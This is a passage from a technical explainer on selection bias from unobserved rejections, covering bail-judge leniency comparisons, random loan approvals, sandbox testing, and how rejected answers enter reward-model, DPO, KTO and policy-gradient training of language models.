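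Unlike a scorecard, a code reviewer may decide without some of the information in the log, so writing time could work as a shadow variable in the example. But if writing time does predict faults, the developers have a good reason to show it to the reviewer, and it will then probably stop being a shadow variable.

Assuming a limit instead supports little of the bank's scorecard. Bücker took nine effects that were statistically significant among existing customers with loans and assumed that a good applicant was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one with the same features. Only one effect, that of the lowest credit-bureau rating, still had a clear direction at the 95% level.

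### Reviewers of differing leniency

Sometimes another reviewer supplies the missing information, because one person may accept what another would have rejected. Suppose a strict and a lenient reviewer each receive 400 of the agent's risky changes, assigned at random. The strict reviewer accepts 120, including 20 faulty ones, and the lenient reviewer accepts 200, including 60 faulty ones. Since the two sets of changes differ only by chance, we can use the lenient reviewer's record to learn about the kind of change the strict reviewer rejected.

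From the strict reviewer's record alone, the fault rate among all risky changes could be between 5% and 75%. The lenient reviewer's record narrows this range to between 15% and 65%. If the lenient reviewer would accept everything that the strict one accepts, the two disagree only on the lenient reviewer's 80 extra acceptances, of which 40 are faulty and 40 are sound. Neither record measures the fault rate among changes that both would reject.

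*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) used this idea to compare New York judges with an algorithm. The judges decided whether defendants would wait for trial at home or in jail, and state law required them to consider only the risk that a defendant would fail to appear in court. Which judge heard a case depended mostly on who was working that day. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more of their defendants, and failures to appear were 9.9% lower.

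To see whether the algorithm could do better, Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, since their outcomes were known. They removed those with the highest predicted risk until the jailing rate matched that of the stricter judges. Failures to appear fell by 20.1%, about twice the reduction the stricter judges achieved. *The Selective Labels Problem* calls this method contraction. It avoids guessing what jailed defendants would have done, because it only adds to the people the lenient judges had already jailed.

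Contraction relies on two assumptions besides the random assignment of cases. Judges must differ enough in leniency for the comparison to be useful. Also, among defendants with the same predicted risk, those released by lenient judges must be as risky on average as those released by strict ones. If lenient judges were unusually good at noticing dangers that the records omit, their skill would make the algorithm look better than it is.

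The method also can't evaluate a rule that jails fewer people than the most lenient judges, who jailed 17% of defendants. Kleinberg and colleagues' best-known estimate is that the algorithm could cut failures to appear by about a quarter without jailing more people. This would mean releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to fill in the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released. Doing so again assumes that outcomes are missing at random, although they found similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have noticed.

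Lenders can use the same approach if they assign applications to staff more or less at random. In *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (2019), Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues studied a high-cost British lender that did this, and estimated the profit on applicants who were only just accepted. They found bias against immigrants and older people when they measured long-run profit, but not when they used the short-run measure the lender used to judge its loan examiners. So even good data on marginal cases can mislead if the recorded outcome is not the one that matters.

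One can also train a model on such data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) treats the choice of decision-maker as an instrumental variable, meaning that it affects whether an outcome appears in the data but not the outcome itself. A shadow variable, by contrast, predicts the outcome but does not affect whether it appears in the data.

Comparisons between judges also show that unrecorded information is not always valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues built a model that predicted the judges' own decisions from the records, and releasing defendants according to this model worked better than the judges' real decisions, so whatever else the judges were reacting to mostly added noise. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, likewise found that 90% of the bail judges studied did worse than an algorithm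 when they overrode it. Where unrecorded information adds little, the bias from missing outcomes may be small. The bias is likely to be larger in code review, because a reviewer who reads each change probably has better information than a judge in a short hearing. Only a similar comparison, or a direct test of rejected changes, would show how large it is.

Differences in leniency don't help with proposals that everyone rejects. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that the bail methods depend on cases where people disagree. An automated system with one fixed threshold always decides identical cases the same way, so its log contains no disagreements.

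### Accepting in order to learn

Computer scientists call this kind of problem "apple tasting" because the only way to find out whether an apple is good is to bite into it. Each acceptance has an immediate good or bad effect and also provides information for later decisions.

Suppose a repaid loan earns a lender $100 and a default costs it $400. The lender has never lent to a certain group and thinks it equally likely that 10% or 40% of its members would default. At 10%, a loan earns $50 on average, and at 40% it loses $100. Averaged over the two possibilities, a loan loses $25, so a lender that considers only the next loan will decline everyone in the group and never learn whether it was right. One hundred trial loans would cost $2,500 on average but would almost certainly reveal the default rate. If the rate turned out to be 10%, later loans to the group would earn $50 each on average.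 This has a one-half chance, so the trial pays for itself if the lender expects more than 100 further applicants.

*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* works out the best strategy in a simplified case where all applicants look the same. If the decision-maker cares less about the future than the present, it is sometimes best to reject everyone from some point on. If only the long-run average matters, the best strategy always keeps some chance of acceptance, however bad the results so far, because learning from further acceptances causes only temporary losses but brings a permanent benefit.

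A decision-maker who accepts too readily will see the bad outcomes and can correct the mistake. Nothing corrects a mistaken rejection. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) analyses this for a program that tries out changes to a video-understanding system and drops those that do badly in a noisy first test. A useful change is lost for good with probability

$$P_{\text{lost}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\omega-\Delta}{\sigma}\right)(1-\rho)$$

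Here Δ is the true improvement, σ is the size of the noise, ω is how much luck inflated the current version's score, and ρ is the chance of reconsidering a rejected change. Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the improvement is half the size of the noise and the current version's score is accurate, the program loses 31% of such changes. If luck inflated the current score by as much as the improvement, it loses half. Reconsidering one rejected change in five would reduce these figures to 25% and 40%.

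Learning in small steps is usually better. *Optimal Information Acquisition Strategies* (2024) finds that a series of small experiments is better than one large one for an online lender that cannot choose its interest rate.

### Random approval

With random approval, a lender gives loans to a randomly chosen subset of the applicants it would normally decline, so their selection can't depend on anything a loan officer noticed. Each of them can therefore represent a known number of declined applicants, which solves the problem that made reweighting fail. Every kind of applicant, including those below a strict cut-off, also has some chance of acceptance.

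For example, if the invented lender had 10,000 applicants instead of 1,000, it would decline 3,900. Approving 2% of these at random would mean 78 loans, of which about 32 would default. Each of the 78 counts 50 times, and the resulting estimate of the overall default rate would typically be within about 2 percentage points of the true 22%, which is easily enough to show that 15.5% is too low. Approving 5% would mean 195 loans and about 81 defaults, and would reduce the typical error to 1.4 points. The number of approvals matters more than the percentage. With only 1,000 applicants, a 2% rate would mean 8 loans and a typical error of nearly 7 points.

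The approvals have to stay random. If loan officers can veto the applicants who look worst, the sample has the same selection bias as the accepted loans.

*The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) tests random approval for a lender that keeps retraining its model. An earlier simulation, *The Impact of Pseudo-Science in Financial Loans Risk Prediction* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2025), shows how such a cycle works. A bank trains a model on a random sample of clients. In each round, it considers a new random group, accepts those the model predicts will repay, adds them to its data and retrains. Because the datasets contain everyone's true outcome, the researchers can compare the bank's model with one trained on all the data.

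The 2026 study evaluated several methods of reject inference with two types of model on three real datasets. Over repeated retraining, accuracy rose while recall, the share of defaulters that the model identifies, collapsed. This can happen because most clients don't default. Suppose 100 of 1,000 clients will default. A model that flags 120 clients, including 50 of the defaulters, classifies 88% of clients correctly. A model that flags only 10, including 8 defaulters, classifies 90.6% correctly but misses 92 of the 100 defaulters.

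When Scarone and Baeza-Yates let the lender approve some rejected applicants, the model's recall, or its ability to screen out defaulters, improved, but its accuracy was highest without these approvals. A lender that judged the experiment by accuracy would therefore cancel it. In the 2025 simulation, accuracy fell slightly while precision and recall rose.

Scarone and Baeza-Yates found that approving 2% to 5% was enough to diagnose how serious the problem was, at almost no cost. The figures for 10,000 applicants above make this plausible, but diagnosing the problem takes much less data than correcting it. Only 4 of the 78 random loans in that example would be in the low-risk band, far too few to correct a model's predictions there. The low cost also comes from experiments on existing datasets, and a real lender's cost would depend on the size of its loans and how many of the people it declines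 would default.

Results from outside lending also support using some randomness. *Sayer* (2021), a study of automatic settings in computer systems, compared several ways of predicting how well a decision rule would work. Three methods that did not use random exploration ranked the rules incorrectly. Inverse-propensity weighting on randomised data was right on average but very noisy. Sayer's method reduced the noise by using what some decisions reveal about others. For instance, waiting ten minutes for a machine to respond also shows what would have happened after a five-minute wait, much as a lenient judge's record shows what a stricter judge would have seen.

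Mixing in data from outside the loop helps here too. *NOVA* (2026) proves that if each round of retraining stays tied to a fixed, varied source of proposals, the system will eventually try everything, but the proof doesn't establish how long that would take.

The share of applicants approved at random can vary between groups. *Hidden Tails* shows how to choose which missing outcomes to look up first to narrow the limits on a model's largest errors. It prioritizes groups whose outcomes are most uncertain and would most affect the measured error, relative to the cost of finding them out. In experiments that hid known loan repayments, revealing about 16% of the hidden outcomes in this order removed a median of 61% of the uncertainty, compared with 16% when the outcomes were chosen at random. A lender could likewise approve a larger share of some groups, as long as it still chooses at random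 within each group and records the shares.

### When approval would be dangerous or unfair

A court can't release dangerous defendants at random, and a company shouldn't let an agent delete a customer's data to find out whether the customer needed it. Even an ordinary loan may harm a borrower who can't repay it. A lender can limit random approvals to small loans or to applicants just below the cut-off, but then it learns only about those cases.

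*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes between outcomes that exist but are hidden and outcomes that only acceptance creates. What can replace approval depends on which kind is missing. For example, a rejected code change has its faults whether or not anyone merges it, while a declined loan has no repayment record.

When outcomes are hidden, the best substitute is often to test a random sample of the rejected changes in a sandbox, a separate copy of the system with no real users or money. But a sandbox reveals only the faults its tests trigger, so the measured fault rate is best treated as a minimum. For example, a change to the payment code might handle a thousand recorded payments correctly but fail on a type of card that isn't among them. Sandboxes are also less useful when the outcome depends on other people. An agent can email a simulated customer, but the real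 customer's reply remains unknown.

When nobody can run the proposal safely, a second reviewer can assess it, although this gives another verdict and not an outcome. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) studies calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, where outcomes are available only for calls that staff follow up. Its method combines these outcomes with expert judgement where experts consistently agree. In simulations with missing outcomes, the method beat the alternatives in every scenario except one, which the paper describes as the method's failure mode. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that all the experts share. A second opinion is therefore most useful for finding careless or inconsistent rejections, especially if the second reviewer doesn't know what the first decided. If the second reviewer can also overturn rejections, some outcomes will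 follow, but only for proposals that this reviewer liked.

Sometimes the outcome of a rejected case can be observed without approving it. For example, a credit bureau may have records of how a declined applicant repaid a loan from another lender, but only for applicants whom another lender accepted, perhaps on different terms.

Market prices are easier to follow. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (Kamat, 2026) describes a way to track cryptocurrency tokens after an automated trading system declines to buy them. A token's price keeps moving whether or not the system buys, so a separate program can record it. The record still doesn't show exactly what would have happened with a purchase, because an order could have moved the price or failed to go through.

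The data covered 2,997 rejections of 457 tokens over about nine days. Every token had some follow-up, but only 49% of the rejections had a matching price record. Kamat explained in an October 2026 correction that the tracker had started late, missing 731 rejections, and had kept only one record per token, so it stopped following a rejection whenever the system rejected the same token again. It had also followed each token for at most 24 hours, not the 8.6 days the paper had described. A tracker that started before the first rejection and kept a separate record for each one would have avoided most of these gaps.

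## What rejected answers add to preference training

Random approval and sandboxes help people find out how rejected proposals would have worked. Developers who train a chatbot to write answers that people like often don't need this information, because the rejection itself records what the person decided. How much rejected answers add depends on the training method. Some methods require them, but one of the most common discards them, and there is a good mathematical argument for doing so.

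### Answers that lose a comparison

A reward model usually learns from pairs. For a prompt *x*, a person prefers one answer, *y_w*, to another, *y_l*, and the model gives each a score *r*. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that the person prefers the first answer. Training minimises

$$L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

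If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected answer scores 1, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is σ(1), or 73%. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the scores, it can't be computed without the rejected answer. But the scores have no zero point, so we can't tell from them whether the person would have accepted both answers or neither.

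How often the losing answer in a pair is acceptable depends on how the pairs are made. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses a common method, which samples *N* answers to a prompt and picks the best as the winner. The loser is either the worst answer or a random one of those not picked. Suppose people would accept 70% of a chatbot's answers, whatever the prompt. With four answers per prompt, a randomly chosen loser would be acceptable 60% of the time, and the worst of the four 24% of the time.

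The scores also depend on how many answers the winner was chosen from. Pukdee and colleagues derive what the reward model learns when the winner is the best of *N* answers and the loser comes from a separate random draw. If there are many possible answers, each of them rare, an answer that beats a share *F* of the others gets a score of (*N* − 1) log *F*, plus a constant. An answer that beats half the others therefore scores 2.1 below the best possible one when *N* = 4, and 10.4 below it when *N* = 16. The ranking is correct in both cases, but a very low score is not a reliable sign of a bad answer.

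A larger *N* makes each comparison more informative but leaves fewer comparisons between middling answers. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large *N* when human labels are scarce and a small one when generating answers is the bottleneck.

### Training on pairs directly

In *Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed that developers can skip the separate reward model. They start from the goal of RLHF, which is a high reward with a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The policy that best meets this goal is

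$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving this for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from the other's. Writing *r̂*(*y*) for β log(π(*y*|*x*)/π_ref(*y*|*x*)), the Bradley–Terry loss becomes

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)\big)$$

The gradient of a quantity, written ∇, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to raise that quantity fastest. To reduce the DPO loss, training moves the parameters in the direction

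$$\beta\,\sigma\big(\hat r(y_l)-\hat r(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

The part in square brackets raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the dispreferred one, with equal weight. The factor in front shrinks as the model learns to rank the pair correctly. It is 0.5 at the start, when both values of *r̂* are zero, and about 0.05 once the preferred answer's *r̂* is 3 higher than the other's. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

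Lambert stresses that DPO still learns a reward model at its core, and that it learns this from a fixed set of answers instead of new ones generated by the model being trained.

### Training on single verdicts

Many review logs contain no pairs. A coding agent proposes one change, and the reviewer accepts or rejects it. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, proposed a loss for such records, based on Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people weigh gains and losses. Let ρ be log(π/π_ref) for an answer, which measures how much more likely training has made it, and let *z*₀ be the average of ρ over the model's own answers. In the form that *SLIME* (2026) gives, the loss is

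$$L_{\text{KTO}}=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\big(1-\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0))\big) & \text{for a good answer}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\,\sigma(\beta(\rho-z_0)) & \text{for a bad answer}\end{cases}$$

The developer chooses λ_D and λ_U, for example to give more weight to whichever verdict is rarer. Training on a rejected answer lowers its probability relative to the average answer, even if it isn't paired with a preferred one. The effect is strongest when ρ is close to the average, and about four-fifths weaker when β(ρ − *z*₀) reaches 3 or −3. A rejection that strongly contradicts what the model has learned therefore has little influence, which limits the harm from reviewers' mistakes but can also leave the model's own mistakes uncorrected.

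Ethayarajh and colleagues split each comparison into one "good" and one "bad" example and used KTO to train models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. KTO matched or beat DPO, and still matched it with up to 90% fewer good examples. They also trained models with a simplified form of reinforcement learning, giving a reward of +1 to the preferred answer in each pair and −1 to the rejected one. This did as well as DPO on every model except the largest.

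These models are old, and splitting comparisons is an odd way to test single verdicts, because it labels an acceptable answer "bad" if it lost its comparison. The test still suggests that developers who have only a record of accepted and rejected answers can use the rejections without first collecting comparisons.

### Leaving the rejections out

The simplest alternative is to fine-tune the model on accepted answers only, which researchers call rejection sampling or rejection fine-tuning. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) describes generating several answers to a prompt, ranking them, discarding all but the best, and training the model on what remains as if a person had written it. The loss for each accepted answer is −log π(*y*|*x*), which does not include the rejected answers.

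Policy-gradient methods, the usual form of reinforcement learning for language models, can use both kinds of answer. The basic one, REINFORCE, samples an answer from the current model, gives it a reward *R*, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

The reward *R* is 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. The baseline *b* is a reference level, typically the average reward. Without a baseline, a rejected answer has a weight of zero, so the method learns only from accepted ones. With a baseline of 0.66, the acceptance rate in the running example, each accepted answer has a weight of 0.34 and each rejected one has a weight of −0.66.

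On average, these two versions move the model in the same direction, even though they look very different. Raising the probability of some answers must lower that of others, so ∇log π averages to zero over the model's own answers, and subtracting a constant multiple of it doesn't change the average update.

### The case for discarding rejections

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, give a short derivation that makes the strongest case for keeping only accepted answers. If *a*(*x*, *y*) is the chance that the reviewer accepts answer *y*, then the model's acceptance rate on the prompt is

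$$\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)=\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)$$

Taking the gradient of the logarithm, and using the fact that ∇π = π ∇log π, gives

$$\nabla\log\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)=\frac{\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,a(x,y)}=E\big[\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\mid\text{accepted}\big]$$

If a developer samples fresh answers from the model, discards the rejected ones and averages the gradients of the rest, the average points in exactly the direction that raises the acceptance rate fastest. Davis and Recht prove this for answers that are either right or wrong, but the same proof works when a reviewer is sometimes inconsistent.

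This is consistent with the finding that an accepts-only log can't provide an approval rate, because the engineer in that case didn't know what the agent had proposed. Here, the developer is training the model that makes the proposals, and can calculate how likely each answer was without any record of the rejected ones.

### How discarding changes the training

The identity holds for one prompt at a time. Across prompts, the logarithm changes the priorities, because

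$$\nabla\log\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)=\frac{1}{\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)}\,\nabla\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)$$

A prompt with a low acceptance rate therefore gets more weight. Other methods weight prompts differently. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Davis and Recht show that, with large groups, this weights a prompt with acceptance rate *p* by 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). The table shows how much weight each method gives to the same small rise in acceptance on an easy, a harder and a very hard prompt.

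| Acceptance rate | REINFORCE | Average over accepted answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 30% | 1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 1 | 100 | 10 |

The second column of weights applies only if the developer averages the accepted answers separately for each prompt. If the developer pools all accepted answers instead, a prompt with three times as many counts three times as much. This cancels the factor of 1/*p*, and the result is REINFORCE without a baseline. Two teams could therefore discard the same rejections and still train towards different goals.

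Very hard prompts also often contribute nothing to the update. At an acceptance rate of 1%, all eight sampled answers are rejected 92% of the time, leaving no accepted answers to average. *ANCORA* (2026) gives the general rule that the average update is multiplied by the chance of getting at least one accepted answer. This reduces the weight of 100 in the table to about 8. *SERA* (2026) samples more answers to prompts with low success rates while keeping the total number the same.

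Whether these priorities matter in practice is disputed. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any of them to the plain acceptance rate, because a flexible enough model, trained to the end, would reach 100% on every prompt under all of them. But real training stops long before that. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a method that approximates the logarithm more closely as the number of samples grows did at least as well as GRPO in every setting tested. On mathematics problems, with a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, it was up to 20 times as efficient in its use of repeated attempts.

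That method still uses the rejected answers to reduce noise. Suppose a chatbot writes eight answers to a prompt that all happen to open with a greeting, and the reviewer accepts six. Training on only those six makes greetings more common, although the reviewer didn't care about them. The two rejected answers also had greetings, so subtracting the average gradient over all eight cancels this effect.

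We can work out the size of the benefit for any feature that has nothing to do with acceptance. If a single answer contributes noise with variance *v*, averaging over *K* accepted answers out of *N* leaves a variance of *v*/*K*. Subtracting the average over all *N* reduces it to

$$\frac{v}{K}-\frac{v}{N}$$

The subtraction removes 75% of the variance when six of eight answers are accepted, and 12.5% when only one is. The benefit is not guaranteed for features that do affect acceptance, but *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that the subtraction generally reduced noise, especially with few samples. It requires the text of the rejected answers, because their gradients can't be calculated from a count alone.

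### Old answers

The identity also requires the answers to come from the current model. A batch is already slightly out of date after one training step, because the model has changed, and a review log may be months old.

Suppose the coding agent in the running example has improved since its 660 changes were accepted, and only 1% of its changes are now faulty, compared with 4.5% of those 660. Training on the 660 would pull the agent back towards its old mix of sound and faulty changes and lower its acceptance rate. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) covers the related case in which a fixed reference model, perhaps a stronger teacher, supplies the answers.

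A developer can correct for this by weighting each old answer by its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the old one. This works only if someone recorded the old probabilities or kept the old model. It also has the same weaknesses as inverse-propensity weighting when the two models differ a lot.

Rejections are more useful in this situation because they let the developer calculate approval rates and train a reward model to predict approval. That model can then score new answers, although it becomes less reliable the more they differ from those it was trained on.

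### Experiments that remove one kind of answer

The mathematics shows the direction of the average update, but not how well a model learns from a limited number of samples. Several research groups have tested this by training the same model with only its correct answers, only its incorrect ones, or both. Nearly all of these experiments use mathematics or logic problems that a program checks, so the "rejections" are wrong answers and don't reflect a person's taste or mistakes.

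In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 7,500 competition-style problems from the MATH dataset. The model wrote eight answers to each problem. The table gives the percentage of test problems with at least one correct answer in 1 or 256 attempts. AIME 2025 is a harder mathematics competition.

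| Answers used in training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Both kinds (GRPO) | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Correct only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Incorrect only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct answers at one-tenth weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

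The model trained only on incorrect answers did almost as well on a single attempt as the model trained on both correct and incorrect ones. Training only on correct answers also improved single-attempt results, but with 256 attempts per problem, the model solved fewer MATH problems than before training. It had become more reliable at solutions it already produced often and had lost some of the others. The AIME differences are less certain because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points.

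Zhu and colleagues explain the result at the level of single tokens, the words or parts of words that a model produces one at a time. Suppose the model gives a wrong token a probability of 60%, the right one 30% and a third 10%. Penalising the wrong token lowers its score and raises the scores of the other two in proportion to their probabilities. The right token's score rises three times as much as the third's because the model already gave it three times the probability. Rewarding a token raises its score and lowers the scores of all the others, including other good ones.

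This suggests that penalties should work badly when the model assigns little probability to the right answer. If it gave the right token 0.1% and a second wrong one 39.9%, almost all the probability taken from the first wrong token would go to the second. Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve MATH problems without its usual long reasoning. Training on only incorrect answers brought it to 94.0% on a single attempt, but the model already had the ability, since it scored 94.5% before this training when allowed to reason at length.

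Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested the idea on less familiar tasks using Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems, and SynLogic is a collection of artificial logic puzzles. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model and task | Before training | Both kinds | Incorrect only | Correct only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 68.7 | 70.3 |
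| Llama, MATH500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 36.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 1.5 | 24.8 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 13.0 |

Training on incorrect answers alone didn't help with the logic puzzles, which both models almost always got wrong at first. Wu and colleagues conclude that this kind of training works where a model is already strong, and that correct answers are the safer choice elsewhere. Llama's MATH500 results don't quite fit this conclusion. They count the model as weak at mathematics, but it gained slightly more from incorrect answers than from correct ones.

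On the logic tasks, adding the incorrect answers to the correct ones raised Qwen's gain from 23 points to 41, and Llama's from 12 to 20. This is probably the best evidence here against discarding rejections, because they helped even on tasks where they seem worthless by themselves. Part of the benefit may come simply from having more answers in each training step.

*Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar comparison using two models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, that had already learned to reason at length. Both trained on about 40,000 mathematics problems. On four tests unlike the training data, the smaller model averaged 41.3% before training, 44.9% after training on both kinds of answer, 46.1% with incorrect answers only and 44.1% with correct ones only. The larger model's averages, in the same order, were 59.8%, 64.7%, 64.7% and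 61.3%. Training on correct answers alone lowered the larger model's score on AIME 2024 from 55% to 49%.

In that study, even the "correct only" runs made some use of the incorrect answers. Mu and colleagues used GRPO to calculate each answer's weight from the whole group, then removed the incorrect answers. A correct answer to a hard problem therefore still counted for more than one to an easy problem. A developer who had logged only accepted answers couldn't calculate these weights. Zhu and colleagues gave every correct answer the same reward, so their experiment is closer to discarding rejected answers entirely.

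GRPO wastes many rejections. If the answers to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, every score equals the group's average, so the prompt has no effect on training. When Mu and colleagues sampled eight answers per problem, only 47% of the problems in one popular dataset and 27% in another had both correct and wrong answers.

### Which rejected answers to keep

If storing or training on every rejection is too expensive, a developer must choose among them. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning*, compared selection methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They scored each answer by adding up the model's uncertainty at the answer's most uncertain tokens, on the theory that a high total indicates a solution with many real decisions. Each run trained on half of the sampled answers, and the results are averages over seven mathematics tests.

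When the correct answers were high-scoring, adding random incorrect answers gave an accuracy of 19.3%, while adding only the lowest-scoring incorrect answers gave 17.3%. Li and colleagues conclude that a model needs to see a variety of mistakes. But when they chose the correct answers at random, accuracy was almost the same with random incorrect answers (17.5%) as with low-scoring ones (17.4%). The experiment also restricted the incorrect answers only by keeping the lowest-scoring ones, so it may show that models learn little from low-scoring mistakes rather than that variety is valuable.

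*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) favours plausible mistakes and trains a separate model to produce them. It cites a 2025 study by Hamdan and Yuret, who found that near misses taught a model much more than random wrong answers. The two results are compatible if the useful rejections are the mistakes a model actually tends to make. For someone with a large review log, a random sample of the rejections is a sensible default because it contains such mistakes in roughly the proportions the model made them.

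### How rejected answers can do harm

The DPO loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so a model can reduce it while making both less likely. Suppose the original model gives the preferred answer a probability of 10% and the dispreferred one 5%, and training changes these to 5% and 0.5%. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the model is now half as likely to give the preferred answer. The other 9.5 percentage points have gone to answers that nobody compared, some of which may be worse than either.

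Training against a rejected answer is most likely to lower the probability of the preferred answer too when the two are similar. If two code changes differ by a single line, the network processes them in nearly the same way, so lowering the probability of one tends to lower the other's.

One remedy is to add a term that rewards the preferred answer's probability, such as −α log π(*y_w*|*x*). In the example, halving that probability would increase this term by 0.69α and reduce the DPO loss by 0.077, so the total loss would rise for any α above about 0.11. An older method called SLiC similarly combines a comparison loss with an ordinary language-modelling loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that SLiC did no better than DPO at any model size they tested, and worse at the largest sizes, but the two methods differ in other ways too, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the extra term.

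Penalising an answer that is already rare can also harm good alternatives. Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 70%, answer B 29% and answer C 1%, and the log shows that a person rejected C. The penalty raises the scores of A and B in proportion to their probabilities, so A's score rises much more than B's. After a small training step, A has 70.9%, B has 28.2% and C has 0.9%. B has lost more than five times as much probability as C, although nobody rejected B. If A is overused and B is better, penalising C has made the model worse.

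With fresh samples this seldom matters, because the model would write C only once in a hundred attempts. With a fixed log, training may return to C in every pass through the data. DPO and KTO limit the damage with similar factors that shrink the penalty once C is much less likely than it was. Developers can also drop rejected answers that the current model would almost never write.

Zhu and colleagues found that when they trained a model only on incorrect answers, even freshly sampled ones, its performance declined noticeably after several hundred steps. The version that also trained on correct answers, at one-tenth of their usual weight, avoided this decline and had the best or nearly the best results on most of their tests. Mu and colleagues trained their smaller model on only incorrect answers for the first two stages and on both kinds in the third. It averaged 49.6% over ten tests, including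 some with distracting text added to the prompts, compared with 47.5% when trained on both kinds throughout.

Human rejections carry a further risk because some are mistaken. In the running example, 70 of the 340 rejected changes were sound, so 21% of the penalties would fall on good work, while only 4.5% of the rewards would go to faulty work. Wu and colleagues tested an extreme case by assigning rewards at random. Qwen still improved from 41% to 58% on MATH500, where it was already fairly capable, though it reached 71% with correct rewards. On the logic puzzles, it reached only 10% with random rewards, compared with 43% with correct ones. A reviewer who is right four times out of five is far better than random, but the results suggest that mistaken verdicts do the most damage on tasks the model has yet to learn.

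KTO can allow for mistaken rejections by giving rejections a smaller weight, λ_U, than acceptances. The right weight depends on how often rejections are wrong, which a developer can estimate by having someone test a random sample. If most rejections of one kind turn out to be mistaken, as might happen when a reviewer turns down every change to a certain file, it would be better to leave that kind out of training.

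## Selection bias in feedback on chatbot answers

Most unfavourable reactions to chatbot answers never reach the training data. Developers discard some answers before anyone sees them, paid annotators often have no way to record that every answer was bad, and most users leave without rating anything. Each of these losses biases the reward model differently.

### What annotators don't see or can't record

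Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* that human review tends to concentrate on fluent answers, while weaker ones go unreviewed. Suppose a program removes every answer with invented references before annotators compare the rest. Annotators prefer answers with more references, all of which are genuine, so the reward model learns to score answers with more references higher. If the chatbot then trains without the filter, an answer with ten invented references may outscore one with two genuine ones. Annotators might have objected to the invented references, but the filter kept them from seeing any.

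Forcing annotators to choose between two bad answers causes a different error. Suppose both answers to a medical question give the wrong dose, and 80% of annotators pick the one that sounds more confident. The reward model learns to score the more confident answer log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4, higher. The data don't show that annotators would have preferred "I don't know" to either answer. This happens mostly on questions that the chatbot can't answer, where false confidence does the most harm.

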